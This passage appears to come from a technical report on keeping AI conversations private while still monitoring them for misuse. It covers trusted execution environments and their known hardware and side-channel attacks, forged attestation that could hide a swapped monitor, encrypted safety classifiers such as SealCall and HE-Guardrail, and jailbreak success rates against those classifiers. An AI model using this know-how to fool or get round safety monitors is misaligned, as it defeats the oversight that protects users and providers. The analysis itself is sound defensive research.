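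Christakis and Swire give another reason a provider might prefer not to read chats. Lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew, and a company that monitors closely collects evidence that others can use against it. If the TEE keeps conversations from the company, plaintiffs can still argue that it should have known about a danger, but they will find less proof that it did. The company will also refer fewer threats to the police. Christakis and Swire conclude that accountability would have to focus on how the company designs its classifiers and sets their thresholds. Outsiders would need to see those choices, but Meta keeps its models and prompts private.

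### Mistakes, failures and updates

Tetali of OpenAI lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of using TEEs and related technology for safety. All four can arise in a system like Meta's.

A trust boundary separates what the TEE protects from everything else. A web search sends data across it, and an AI agent that uses email or other online services would do so constantly. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an agent in a TEE but has it send prompts to Claude. Anthropic receives those prompts even if the TEE works perfectly.

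Appeals are difficult because the TEE erases the conversation. If Meta's monitor wrongly refuses a request, nobody at the company can look up what happened. WhatsApp can save a report on the user's phone with the messages, the answer and the TEE's attestation. A user could submit it to show what they wrote and which version of the software checked it. But the feature is off by default, so most people wouldn't have a report when they needed one.

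Engineers can't log in to one of Meta's working TEEs when something goes wrong, so they have to diagnose the fault from approved log entries, counters and a limited set of diagnostic commands. They also can't correct the monitor's past mistakes. Anthropic could screen its contractors' chats afterwards only because it had kept the transcripts, which would have been impossible with a TEE that stored nothing.

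Frequent updates make the code harder for outsiders to inspect. Meta releases a new version of its base software every week, so it would release about 12 during a review as long as Trail of Bits'. It can also withhold the code for some security fixes, typically for up to 90 days, under agreements with the companies that supply them. During that time, outsiders can see the new version's fingerprint but can't examine the code it represents. Delaying the fixes until outsiders approve them would leave known weaknesses open to attackers. A provider could avoid some of this delay by keeping its monitoring rules separate from the rest of the software and requiring an outsider's signature only when the rules change.

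## Known attacks on trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects text only if the processor's secrets stay hidden and the reports it signs are accurate. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly broken one or both of these protections on Intel and AMD server processors.

The threat from an attack depends largely on the access it needs. A technician can open the server and attach hardware to it. An administrator, or a hacker using an administrator's account, can control the host software, which runs the machine outside the TEE. An internet company can only watch encrypted traffic. An AI provider with its own data centre has all of this access, and the TEE is often meant to hide the text from that provider.

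### Attacks on the memory modules

A TEE's encrypted data sits in memory modules, which plug into the same circuit board as the processor. Anyone who can open the server can replace a module or put a small device between it and its slot.

Researchers published four attacks of this kind in 2024 and 2025. They affect SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs; TDX, Intel's newer one for whole virtual machines; and SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer standards for server memory.

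| Attack | Affected products | What it exposed | Is there a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | SEV-SNP on AMD's 3rd and 4th generation EPYC processors | Protected memory and the attestation process | Yes, new firmware |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 | Protected memory on Intel, and the attestation process on AMD | No |
| WireTap | SGX on Intel's 3rd generation Xeon processors with DDR4 | An Intel attestation key | No |
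| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on Intel's 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5, all with DDR5 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a program inside an AMD TEE | No |

BadRAM uses a memory module that reports a false size, which gives the host software a second route to memory it shouldn't be able to access. The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections*. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* (2024) and released firmware that checks for it. The attestation report includes the result, so a bank's software can refuse a machine that hasn't passed. AMD also warned that if the memory modules are unlocked, an attacker with administrator access may be able to carry out the attack without opening the server. Intel's TEEs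 already made a similar check at startup, according to the doctoral thesis of Wilke (2025), one of the BadRAM researchers.

Battering RAM, by many of the same researchers, gets past these checks because its device behaves normally at startup and interferes with memory only later. KU Leuven puts the cost at less than 50 euros and says limited physical access to the motherboard is enough. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack falls outside its threat model, the list of attackers that SEV-SNP is meant to resist.

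WireTap and TEE.fail only listen to the encrypted data travelling between the processor and its memory. This can be enough because the encryption is deterministic. If *k* is the key, *a* the memory address and *x* the data, then the ciphertext is

*c* = *E<sub>k</sub>*(*a*, *x*),

so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A listener can tell when a value has returned, and the pattern of repeats can reveal a secret that a program is using. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers prevented this but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. The server versions gave up that protection to support as much as 1 TB.

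*Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build the attack device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also puts the cost of WireTap at less than $1,000, and says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says it takes three minutes and that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. On either estimate, an attacker could probably carry out the attack during an ordinary maintenance visit.

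In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed which of its processors were affected but said such physical attacks remained out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

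### What a stolen attestation key allows

Stealing the key that signs a processor's attestation reports can do more damage than stealing a single conversation. The attacker can use the key to make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine TEE, and people will then send their conversations to it.

In the earlier example, the bank accepted only a monitor whose measurement began with 4f9a. An engineer with a stolen signing key could use an ordinary computer to run the version that looks for opposition supporters, and sign a report that gives the accepted measurement. The bank's software would find a valid signature and encrypt its questions for that computer, whose operator could read them all. An auditor who relied on the same reports would see nothing wrong. A forged report could also get a key management service to release an AI model's weights.

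According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The manufacturer can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, although the researchers didn't report breaking the protection inside the GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. Because they could also forge the Intel report, the mismatch went undetected. They passed Nvidia's attestation check while running two applications, including a chatbot interface, without TEE protection. Nvidia responded that physical controls, along with protections such as TDX, reduce this risk to its GPUs.

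A customer who checks the processor and the GPU separately needs evidence that they belong to the same machine. *OpenPcc* combines the processor's report with the GPU's, but this provides that evidence only if the processor's report is genuine.

### Attacks through the host software

An administrator can attack a TEE without opening the server, because the host software still starts the machine, assigns its memory and decides when each program runs. None of the attacks below needs special equipment.

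The best-known early example is Foreshadow, which researchers disclosed in 2018. Processors save time by starting work before they know whether they will need it, and Foreshadow used traces of that work to read secrets from Intel's SGX. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) lists SGX keys among the things Foreshadow recovered. At the time, SGX signatures didn't identify the machine that made them, so one compromised processor could cast doubt on all the others. Intel released updates and replaced the affected attestation keys.

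TDX is newer, but it has had serious flaws too. In 2025 Google reviewed version 1.5 with Intel's help, and used its Gemini model to search the code for bugs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes one vulnerability that let the host take complete control of a protected virtual machine, and four that leaked memory from the software that enforces TDX. It is reassuring that outsiders found the flaws and Intel fixed them, but machines with older software had been vulnerable while their attestation looked fine.

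A flaw called TDXRay is more troubling for AI services because it exposes the conversation itself. Before a model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table. *OTRO* (2026) explains that the host can work out the text by observing which parts of the table the tokenizer reads, even though the memory stays encrypted. The TDXRay researchers used this side channel to reconstruct prompts that were more than 90% similar to the originals across several families of models.

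A safety classifier based on a language model normally has a tokenizer too, so putting the monitor in a separate TEE could give the host a second place to observe the text. *OTRO* proposes tokenizers whose memory use doesn't depend on the prompt. A provider could make this change in the AI software without waiting for a new chip. *AMD & Intel Roll Out New Linux Updates For Today's Patch Tuesday* reports that AMD acknowledged the research in May 2026, though the demonstration was on Intel's technology.

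Other parts of an AI system may leak in similar ways. *When Agents Handle Secrets* observed in May 2026 that researchers had not systematically studied side channels in several operations that language models perform inside TEEs. That August, *SparSEEty* described how to extract text from systems that speed up models by skipping some of their calculations. There may be few published attacks on this software because there has been little research.

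AMD has had a longer run of problems in the past two years. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, survey most of them:

| Attack | What the host could do to SEV-SNP | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|
| CounterSEVeillance and Heracles (2025) | Infer secrets from performance counters or changes in encrypted memory | Newer processors can hide both from the host |
| EntrySign (2025) | Load unauthorised microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor | Updates |
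| RMPocalypse (2025) | Corrupt the table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory | Updates |
| StackWarp (2026) | Change data or the order of instructions inside the TEE | Updates |
| Fabricked (2026) | Bypass the protections by changing how data moves through the chip | Updates released or planned for what appears to be the same flaw |

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that seems to match Fabricked and reports that it affects some Zen 5 products. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a separate problem on 4th and 5th generation EPYC processors, where a malicious host could make a TEE's memory lose recent changes. This could corrupt data without necessarily revealing it. In a safety monitor, a corrupted rule or threshold could cause it to miss misuse or flag innocent people.

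An attacker can sometimes change what a TEE does without breaking the processor. Shen and Qin cite BadAML (2025), an attack in which the host put malicious code into tables describing the machine's hardware. The startup measurement didn't cover those tables, so the attestation could be genuine while the operating system inside the TEE ran the attacker's code. Trail of Bits found a similar gap when it reviewed Meta's settings. Shen and Qin suggest stronger isolation within the virtual machine as a defence.

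### The root secret of an older AMD processor

Shen and Qin's own attack shows why a list of fixes can be misleading. With control of the host and its firmware, they extracted the root secret from which an AMD Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Milan is the third generation of AMD's EPYC processors and the first to support SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed those keys so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't compromise newer versions. In simplified form, if *s* is the root secret, *H* a hash function and *v* the firmware's security version, from 0 to 255, the processor derives

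*k<sub>v</sub>* = *H*<sup>255−*v*</sup>(*s*),

where the exponent is the number of times it applies the hash. Newer firmware receives a value with fewer hashes. Anyone who has it can calculate the older values by hashing again, but can't reverse a hash to calculate a newer one. This arrangement works only while *s* stays secret. Someone who has *s* can calculate the value for every version and forge a report from firmware that the machine isn't running.

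Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of the attack, MilanLaunchy, in January 2026, and the second, BadFuse, in April. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD said that MilanLaunchy doesn't work on firmware released since 2021. AMD told the researchers that one of its experts saw no need to act on BadFuse because it depended on MilanLaunchy.

AMD's answer is reasonable for a company that controls its own servers and keeps them up to date. It doesn't help a customer whose provider is the attacker, because the provider can install old firmware and then use the stolen secret to claim the machine is running the new version. WhatsApp's app requires a minimum firmware version, but that kind of check can't detect this forgery. A cautious customer would have to refuse all Milan processors.

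### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone without access to the server or its software may still learn what a conversation is about. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can see the size and timing of each piece.

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or published Whisper Leak, a test of how much message sizes and timings reveal about conversations with language models. They trained classifiers to recognise conversations about whether money laundering is legal from this data alone. Across 28 models from major providers, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall. The attack required no special hardware.

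The team also estimated how the classifiers would perform if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For many models, every flag was correct, though the classifiers found only 5% to 20% of the target conversations. Such performance would be alarming in a country that punishes people for asking about a banned subject, because a government could frighten people without finding every such conversation.

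However, the comparison set contained only about 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to measure a very low false alarm rate. If the true rate were one in 12,000 and a classifier found 10% of target conversations, it would produce about 8.3 false alarms for every correct flag at the ratio in the estimate. The experiment shows that topics leak, but its perfect precision might not hold across millions of conversations.

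OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each part of a streamed answer. Mistral introduced a similar change, and xAI also deployed a defence. Microsoft said its fix had reduced the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending words in larger groups, and inserting extra messages. Each defence made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

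A TEE needs the same defences, since its encrypted answers also travel over ordinary networks. If a monitor inside the TEE sends a message only when it detects misuse, anyone watching the network can tell that it has flagged something. A provider could hide this by making the monitor send a message of the same length every hour, whether or not there was an alert. This would delay urgent warnings by up to an hour, so a shorter interval would be better for serious threats.

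Another customer might learn a user's prompts without watching the network. *OpenPcc* cites work by Wu and colleagues in which prompts leaked through a cache of intermediate results that several users shared. *OpenPcc*'s design erases each request's entries from the cache before the answer leaves the machine, so the machine can't reuse them to save computing time when people send similar prompts.

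### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD designed their server TEEs for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep intruders away from the machines. The TEE is meant to protect a customer from a hacked administrator's account or another customer on the same server, while locks and guards are meant to prevent physical attacks. The vendors state this limit in their technical documents. Protecting every server against an attacker with unlimited time and equipment would be expensive, and many customers trust their cloud company not to attack its own hardware.

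Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs specifically so that people don't have to trust the operator. They demonstrated their attack on BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, where a dishonest operator could extract secrets and profit from other people's transactions. Some blockchain networks let anyone with suitable hardware join, so an attacker can own the machine and work on it at home. The Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticised "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" from large and small companies that use TEEs.

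Unlike an anonymous blockchain operator, a large AI provider has a reputation to lose, and an attack would require the cooperation of staff who might report it. But a provider that claims it can't read its users' text is describing its own abilities, and it usually controls the building where the chips run. A government could also order it to attach a listening device costing less than $1,000. Chip vendors are entitled to exclude this attack from their security guarantees, but a provider that uses their chips shouldn't tell users that reading their text is impossible.

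Protecting AI models raises the same problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that, for the most dangerous models, RAND recommends TEEs that resist physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's current server products don't promise this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also make the service provider responsible for ensuring that nobody has stolen the hardware's private key. A cloud company can give a customer that guarantee, but an AI provider that owns the hardware is vouching for itself.

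### Ways to protect the machine

One solution is for a separate company to run the data centre. If an AI provider rents servers from Amazon, it can't secretly attach a device to the memory unless Amazon helps or an intruder gets into the data centre. Users still have to trust Amazon. The arrangement adds less protection when the cloud company also runs the model and the monitor, as Amazon can for Claude on Amazon Bedrock.

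The customer also needs to know that the machine is in that building. Since TEE.fail, some operators have started to verify locations, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove which data centre a protected virtual machine is running in. Chuang and colleagues suggest going further by keeping a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and accepting only those. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless. The operator must still protect servers during delivery and repair, because a key stolen from a listed processor would work.

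Tamper evidence can help with this. Gloria Z mentions security cameras and locked cages, which deter a dishonest employee but do much less against the company that owns the cameras. Apple photographs the components of its Private Cloud Compute servers before sealing them, fits each server with a tamper switch, and has an independent observer monitor the checks on arrival. An outside observer makes secret changes harder but would need to watch repairs as well. Operators could also retire a server's attestation key whenever someone opens the case unexpectedly.

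Some designs make it difficult for an attacker to target a particular user. Apple sends requests through a relay that another company runs, so the machine that processes a question doesn't receive the user's internet address. *OpenPcc* points out that an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the machine to link a question to that address.

Suppose an attacker controls 10 of a provider's 10,000 machines, and the system assigns each request at random. A single request has a 0.1% chance of reaching one of the attacker's machines. If a user sends 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one reaches them is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%, but on average the attacker would see only one request and wouldn't know who sent it. Random assignment therefore helps much more against an attacker who wants to read a particular journalist's conversations than against one who will read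 anyone's. It fails if the provider can direct the journalist's traffic to a chosen machine, or if the text of a request identifies the journalist.

Hiding users' identities, as Meta's system does, also makes it harder for a monitor to link requests from the same person. A service could use a temporary identifier that only the monitor can interpret, but a provider that routed requests by that identifier could target people again.

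Better memory encryption would deal with the cause of WireTap and TEE.fail. If the processor included a counter *n* that changed every time it wrote to memory, the ciphertext would become

*c* = *E<sub>k</sub>*(*a*, *n*, *x*),

and the same data would look different each time. The processor would have to keep track of the counters. As an illustration, an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block would take up 128 GB on a server with 1 TB of protected memory, and reading the counters would slow the machine. Better designs can use less, but Chuang and colleagues say that doing this at server scale needs more research.

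AMD's Zen 5 processors hide encrypted memory from the host software, which blocks some earlier attacks. The TEE.fail attack bypassed this protection by intercepting data on the memory's physical connection. Customers who need protection from a server's owner will have to wait for new hardware or rely on someone else to guard the machine.

### Which adversaries a TEE stops today

A TEE with current firmware and carefully reviewed software should stop an employee who tries to look up a conversation. It should also stop a hacker who copies the server's memory or disks, because the copy will be encrypted. Both are realistic threats to the conversations that AI companies store today, so a TEE could be a substantial improvement over rules about who may open a chat.

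Trusted execution environments offer useful but less reliable protection against an administrator who controls the host. The attacks take considerable skill, and vendors have fixed many of the flaws, but side channels such as TDXRay may remain open until providers change their AI software. An internet company can't read the text, though it may be able to guess the topic if the service doesn't disguise its traffic.

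Current Intel and AMD server TEEs don't reliably stop someone who can open the machine, including a provider willing to do so. A bank that fears its AI provider should ask for a TEE in a building run by a company it trusts more, and for a list of approved processors. Someone using a chatbot that runs in the provider's own data centre usually can't ask for this, so they still have to trust the provider not to tamper with its servers.

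## Checking text while it stays encrypted

A trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts text inside the machine, so someone who can open the server may be able to read it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this risk because it allows calculations on encrypted text, and only the key holder can read the result. A provider could check a bank's messages for misuse without having the key.

This protection makes models much slower. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that run under homomorphic encryption, found them roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary ones. TEEs slow a model by less than a third in published tests. But a safety monitor can be much smaller than a language model, and some small monitors already run on encrypted data in a fraction of a second.

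### A score computed on ciphertext

Suppose a monitor describes each message by two numbers, called features. One counts mentions of hacking tools, and the other counts signs that the writer has permission to test a system. The monitor multiplies them by the weights 2 and −1 and adds the results. A message with the features (3, 4) gets the score

2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2.

A toy form of encryption lets the provider calculate this without seeing the features. The bank picks a secret key, 37. To encrypt a number *x*, it picks a random number *r* and sends the pair (*r*, *x* + 37*r*), keeping only the last two digits of the second number.

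1. The bank encrypts 3 with *r* = 12. Since 3 + 444 = 447, it sends (12, 47).
2. It encrypts 4 with *r* = 25. Since 4 + 925 = 929, it sends (25, 29).
3. The provider doubles the first pair to get (24, 94), then subtracts the second to get (−1, 65).
4. The bank decrypts the result by calculating 65 − 37 × (−1) = 102. The last two digits give the score, 2.

The provider has applied its weights correctly without learning the features or the score. This toy version is easy to break, because anyone who knew a few messages and their ciphertexts could work out the key. Real schemes use thousands of much larger numbers and add a small random error to each ciphertext, which makes the key extremely hard to find.

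Each ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the system has to refresh it in a slow operation called bootstrapping. Computing a weighted sum doesn't require bootstrapping, but running a language model requires it many times.

Most current systems for encrypted language models use CKKS, a 2017 scheme for approximate arithmetic. CKKS can only add numbers, multiply them and move them around within a ciphertext (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, *Cerium*, 2025), so it can't directly check whether a score is above a threshold or compute many of the functions inside a language model. Designers approximate these operations with long sums and products.

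### Whoever holds the key learns the verdict

In the example, the bank learns that the score is 2 and the provider learns nothing. If the monitor's rule is to block any message that scores above 1, the bank's software should block this one, but the provider can't tell whether it does. A bank that wants to catch a careless AI agent has good reason to follow the rule, but a criminal front company would ignore it.

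Giving the provider the key would defeat the purpose of the encryption, because the provider could decrypt the features as well as the score. The bank and the provider could instead each hold part of the key, so that neither could decrypt anything alone. They could then agree to decrypt only verdicts, or only some verdicts, as Apple's abandoned photo-matching plan would have revealed matches only when their number passed a threshold.

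Leaving the key with the customer helps protect against a dishonest provider. If an engineer changed the weights to detect supporters of the opposition party, the provider would get an encrypted score that it couldn't read. That protection disappears if the bank sends verdicts back to the provider, because the bank can't easily tell what the score measured.

Homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove that the provider did the right calculation. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that a dishonest server could return incorrect results. They also note that the server can still see the size of the input and which model processed it.

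### SealCall's check on AI agents

In October 2026, researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University published SealCall, an encrypted monitor for AI agents. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent that can read internal pricing documents but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. An outside company that specialises in agent safety could check each email before it goes out, but it would ordinarily have to see the user's instructions, the recipient, the email and where its contents came from.

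SealCall divides the work between three domains:

- The agent execution domain runs the agent, which proposes an action such as sending the email.
- The user control domain contains a trusted program called the controller. It reads the user's task, the proposed action and relevant earlier steps, and turns them into a list of numbers. It encrypts the list and keeps the key.
- The audit service domain belongs to the outside company. Its server compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores.

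The controller decrypts the scores and makes the decision. If *z* is the list for the proposed action and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the list for unsafe example *j*, it calculates

*s* = max<sub>*j*</sub> (*z* · *p<sub>j</sub>*),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, as in the toy example. The controller blocks the action if *s* reaches a set threshold. It also checks that the agent hasn't changed the action while waiting, and keeps the action blocked if no valid answer arrives.

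The outside company never receives the task, the action or the history in readable form. It can still see when requests arrive and how large they are, and it knows the contents of any unsafe examples it supplied.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 717 safe and 535 unsafe actions from two public collections of agent tests. Its F1 score was 0.840, and it wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe actions. At that rate, an agent that took 50 safe actions a day would have five or six of them wrongly blocked each day. When the team set the threshold to allow a 10% false alarm rate on one part of the data, SealCall had a 15.3% false alarm rate on the rest and caught 82.3% of unsafe actions.

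Encryption caused none of these errors. In all 760 comparisons, the encrypted calculation led to the same decision as the unencrypted one. Those comparisons cover far fewer than 760 separate actions, because they include four scoring methods and count the same actions twice with different data layouts. There is also a mathematical reason to expect agreement. If encryption changes each similarity by at most *ε*, it can change the decision only when *s* is within *ε* of the threshold. The largest change the team measured for SealCall's usual layout was about 0.0000015.

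Each encrypted score took an average of 0.176 seconds to compute on one thread of an Intel Core Ultra 5 processor, with 256 numbers per action and 16 unsafe examples. The total was 0.663 seconds, including the controller's preparation but excluding network delay. Many agents could wait that long before sending an email.

### Where SealCall falls short

A simpler method, logistic regression, did better, scoring 0.913 on the same inputs. It calculates a weighted sum much like the one in the toy example. In the team's speed test it took 0.043 seconds, about a quarter of SealCall's time. SealCall's method has the advantage of showing the user which unsafe example an action resembled.

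SealCall showed a more serious weakness when the team changed what the user had authorised. The team wrote 80 scenarios in which the agent proposed the same action after the same history, but the user's instructions made the action safe in one case and unsafe in another. Each case came in two wordings, making four versions per scenario. Neither SealCall nor any other method that the team tried on these scenarios got all four versions right in any of them. A monitor has to tell such cases apart to decide whether a quotation may go to a particular customer.

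The tests also used recorded actions, so they don't show whether an agent could still finish its job after a refusal or whether an attacker could adapt. SealCall's privacy claim assumes the outside company follows the agreed calculation. A dishonest company couldn't read the text, but it could return a false score that lets an unsafe action through.

The user may not need the outside server. The controller already reads everything and does most of the language processing, and scoring an unencrypted list locally takes about 19 microseconds, roughly 9,000 times less than the encrypted version. The outside company could send its unsafe examples to the user instead. It might refuse to keep them secret this way, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the controller could already work them out from the similarity scores. Hiding them would require a different protocol that returned only the verdict.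 The strongest remaining argument for the service is that the company can update its examples without every user having to install them.

### When someone shares a decrypted score

Sharing decrypted results from the CKKS encryption scheme can expose the secret key. In 2020, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that the small errors in these results contain information about the key. Someone who has both the ciphertext and the exact decrypted result may be able to recover the key and decrypt everything else it protects. Li and Micciancio demonstrated the attack against several widely used software libraries using ordinary computers.

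The library developers responded by adding random noise to decrypted results or by warning users not to share them. In 2024, Qian Guo and colleagues still recovered keys from a system that added enough noise for typical calculations but not for the worst case. Adding more noise prevents this attack but makes the results less accurate.

This attack doesn't affect SealCall as designed, because its controller doesn't share the decrypted scores. But an outside company might reasonably ask for the scores to investigate false alarms. The company already has the ciphertexts, so a user who sent it the exact scores could be giving it the key. Sending only a category and severity would reveal much less.

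### A refusal that the key holder can't skip

Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, found a way to enforce a verdict without letting the provider see it. The user encrypts a prompt and keeps the key. The provider runs both its language model and a safety classifier on the encrypted prompt. The classifier produces an encrypted number *g*, which is 1 if the prompt is safe and 0 if it is harmful. The provider then combines the model's answer *Y* with a standard refusal *R*:

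*Z* = *gY* + (1 − *g*)*R*.

The user decrypts *Z* and gets the answer if *g* is 1 or the refusal if *g* is 0. The provider sends only this combined result, so the user receives no separate verdict that they could ignore.

In practice *g* is only approximately 0 or 1. If it were 0.01 for a harmful prompt, the result would contain a trace of the blocked answer. The provider therefore adds random noise that hides the trace when *g* is near 0 and almost disappears when *g* is near 1.

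The encrypted classifiers made the same decision as the unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases, but the classifiers were weak. Min and colleagues tested three of them on six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Without a classifier, an average of 11.0% of the attacks produced a harmful answer. Meta's Llama Guard 3 reduced this to 7.1% and wrongly refused 1.8% of harmless prompts. With the other two, the averages were 10.8% and 11.0%. Against attacks spread over several messages, Llama Guard reduced the success rate only from 16.3% to 16.2%.

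The provider never learns that it has refused a request, so it can't ban someone who keeps trying. Meta's private chatbot has the same limitation, but it runs at normal speed inside a TEE. Combining the answer and refusal works only if the provider also runs the main model under encryption, which is very slow.

### Splitting the text between computers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In the toy example, the bank could split each feature into two random-looking parts and send them to two servers. It might split 3 into 10 and −7, and 4 into 1 and 3. One server calculates 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, and the other calculates 2 × (−7) − 3 = −17. The results add up to the score, 2, but neither server has learned the features.

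The parties can agree on who receives the result. Sending it only to the provider would suit a monitor that releases only a safety signal. However, the two servers could recover the features by combining their parts, so the bank has to trust that they won't do this. In other versions, the user's own computer does one side of the work, which avoids that problem but requires the computer to stay connected.

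A weighted sum with public weights is easy to calculate this way. A language model is much harder, because the parties have to exchange data at many steps. *PUMA* (2023) was the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model this way, and it took about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, reports that most tests of cryptographic methods still stop at models the size of BERT, a 2018 language model whose basic version has about 110 million parameters. It also notes that none of these methods works unless the provider agrees to run it.

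The slowness encouraged researchers to try shortcuts. As a language model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called internal states. *PermLLM* (2024) shuffled some of these, then revealed them to the computers doing the work. Its designers advertised private inference "within 3 seconds" in the title and tested it on a model with more than 6 billion parameters. They expected the shuffling to protect the prompt because the number of possible orders is enormous.

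In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from a model's internal states, even when those states had been shuffled or had noise added. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), the same team reported recovering between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts in full under the strongest shuffling they tested. They concluded that PermLLM and two similar schemes, STIP and Centaur, were insecure. The attacker has to be one of the parties doing the calculation and generally needs the model's weights, which anyone can download for many models. Decoding a 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes.

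Thomas and colleagues proposed a replacement called Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens among several computers so that none of them sees enough to reconstruct the prompt. Cascade is much faster than full cryptography, and it resisted both their own attack and earlier ones. However, resisting known attacks is weaker evidence of security than a proof based on a well-studied mathematical problem. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested four other practical defences for internal states and found that none fully prevented recovery of the text.

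These results also matter for monitors that don't use encryption. A company that sends a model's internal states to an outside monitor should protect them as carefully as the text itself, even though they look like meaningless numbers. SealCall encrypts its lists of numbers for a similar reason.

### Keywords, proofs and user reports

Older systems can check encrypted text without running a language model on it. In 2015, Justine Sherry and colleagues published BlindBox, a system for companies that inspect network traffic for malware or leaked documents. The sender's software encrypted small pieces of the traffic so that an inspection device could tell whether any matched its keywords without reading the rest. Setting up a connection took about a minute and a half with 3,000 rules. Keyword matching is better suited to detecting known malware than harmful requests to an AI model.

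Searchable encryption does a similar job for stored files, but it usually reveals to the server's operator which encrypted files match each search. In 2015, David Cash and colleagues showed that an operator who already knew much of the files' contents could often use these matches to identify the search terms. Designers can hide the matches by adding false ones or by disguising which files a search accesses, but this takes more storage or time.

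Paul Grubbs and colleagues introduced zero-knowledge middleboxes in 2022. In this method, the user's computer proves that its encrypted traffic obeys a rule. A school network, for example, could require proof that a request isn't for a blocked website. The proof reveals nothing else about the request, and the network can refuse traffic without one. Checking a proof took 2 to 5 milliseconds in the most favourable tests, while creating one took the user's computer several seconds. Proving the verdict of a large classifier would take far more computation. The provider also couldn't keep the rule secret, because the user's computer has to know it.

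Message franking lets a messaging company verify a user's report without reading messages in advance. Facebook introduced it for encrypted chats in 2016. The sender's app attaches a kind of cryptographic seal to each message, and Facebook marks the seal without seeing the message's contents. If the recipient reports the message, Facebook can check that it matches the seal, which stops recipients from inventing messages and senders from denying ones they sent.

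In 2018, Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues found a flaw in how Facebook handled attachments that let a sender deliver an abusive image the recipient could see but couldn't successfully report. Facebook fixed the problem, and cryptographers have since designed encryption that ties each ciphertext to a single message. Verified reports could help someone who receives a harmful answer from a chatbot, but they do little against a user who asks for help with an attack and gets it, since that user has no reason to report the conversation.

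### How fast encrypted language models run

Published speeds vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer one token at a time. Jayashankar and colleagues used several GPUs, while Fan, Chen and colleagues used only one in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026).

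Other papers focus on generating text. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) saves time by encrypting only the last part of a long prompt. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines CKKS with another encryption scheme that handles some functions better, and estimates the total time from measurements of each part. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) lets the user go offline while the server writes the whole answer.

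| Source | Model and task | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | BERT-Base, one input | 8.8 seconds | Several GPUs |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, processing a prompt | 43 seconds | Several GPUs |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, processing 128 tokens | 366 seconds | One H100 GPU |
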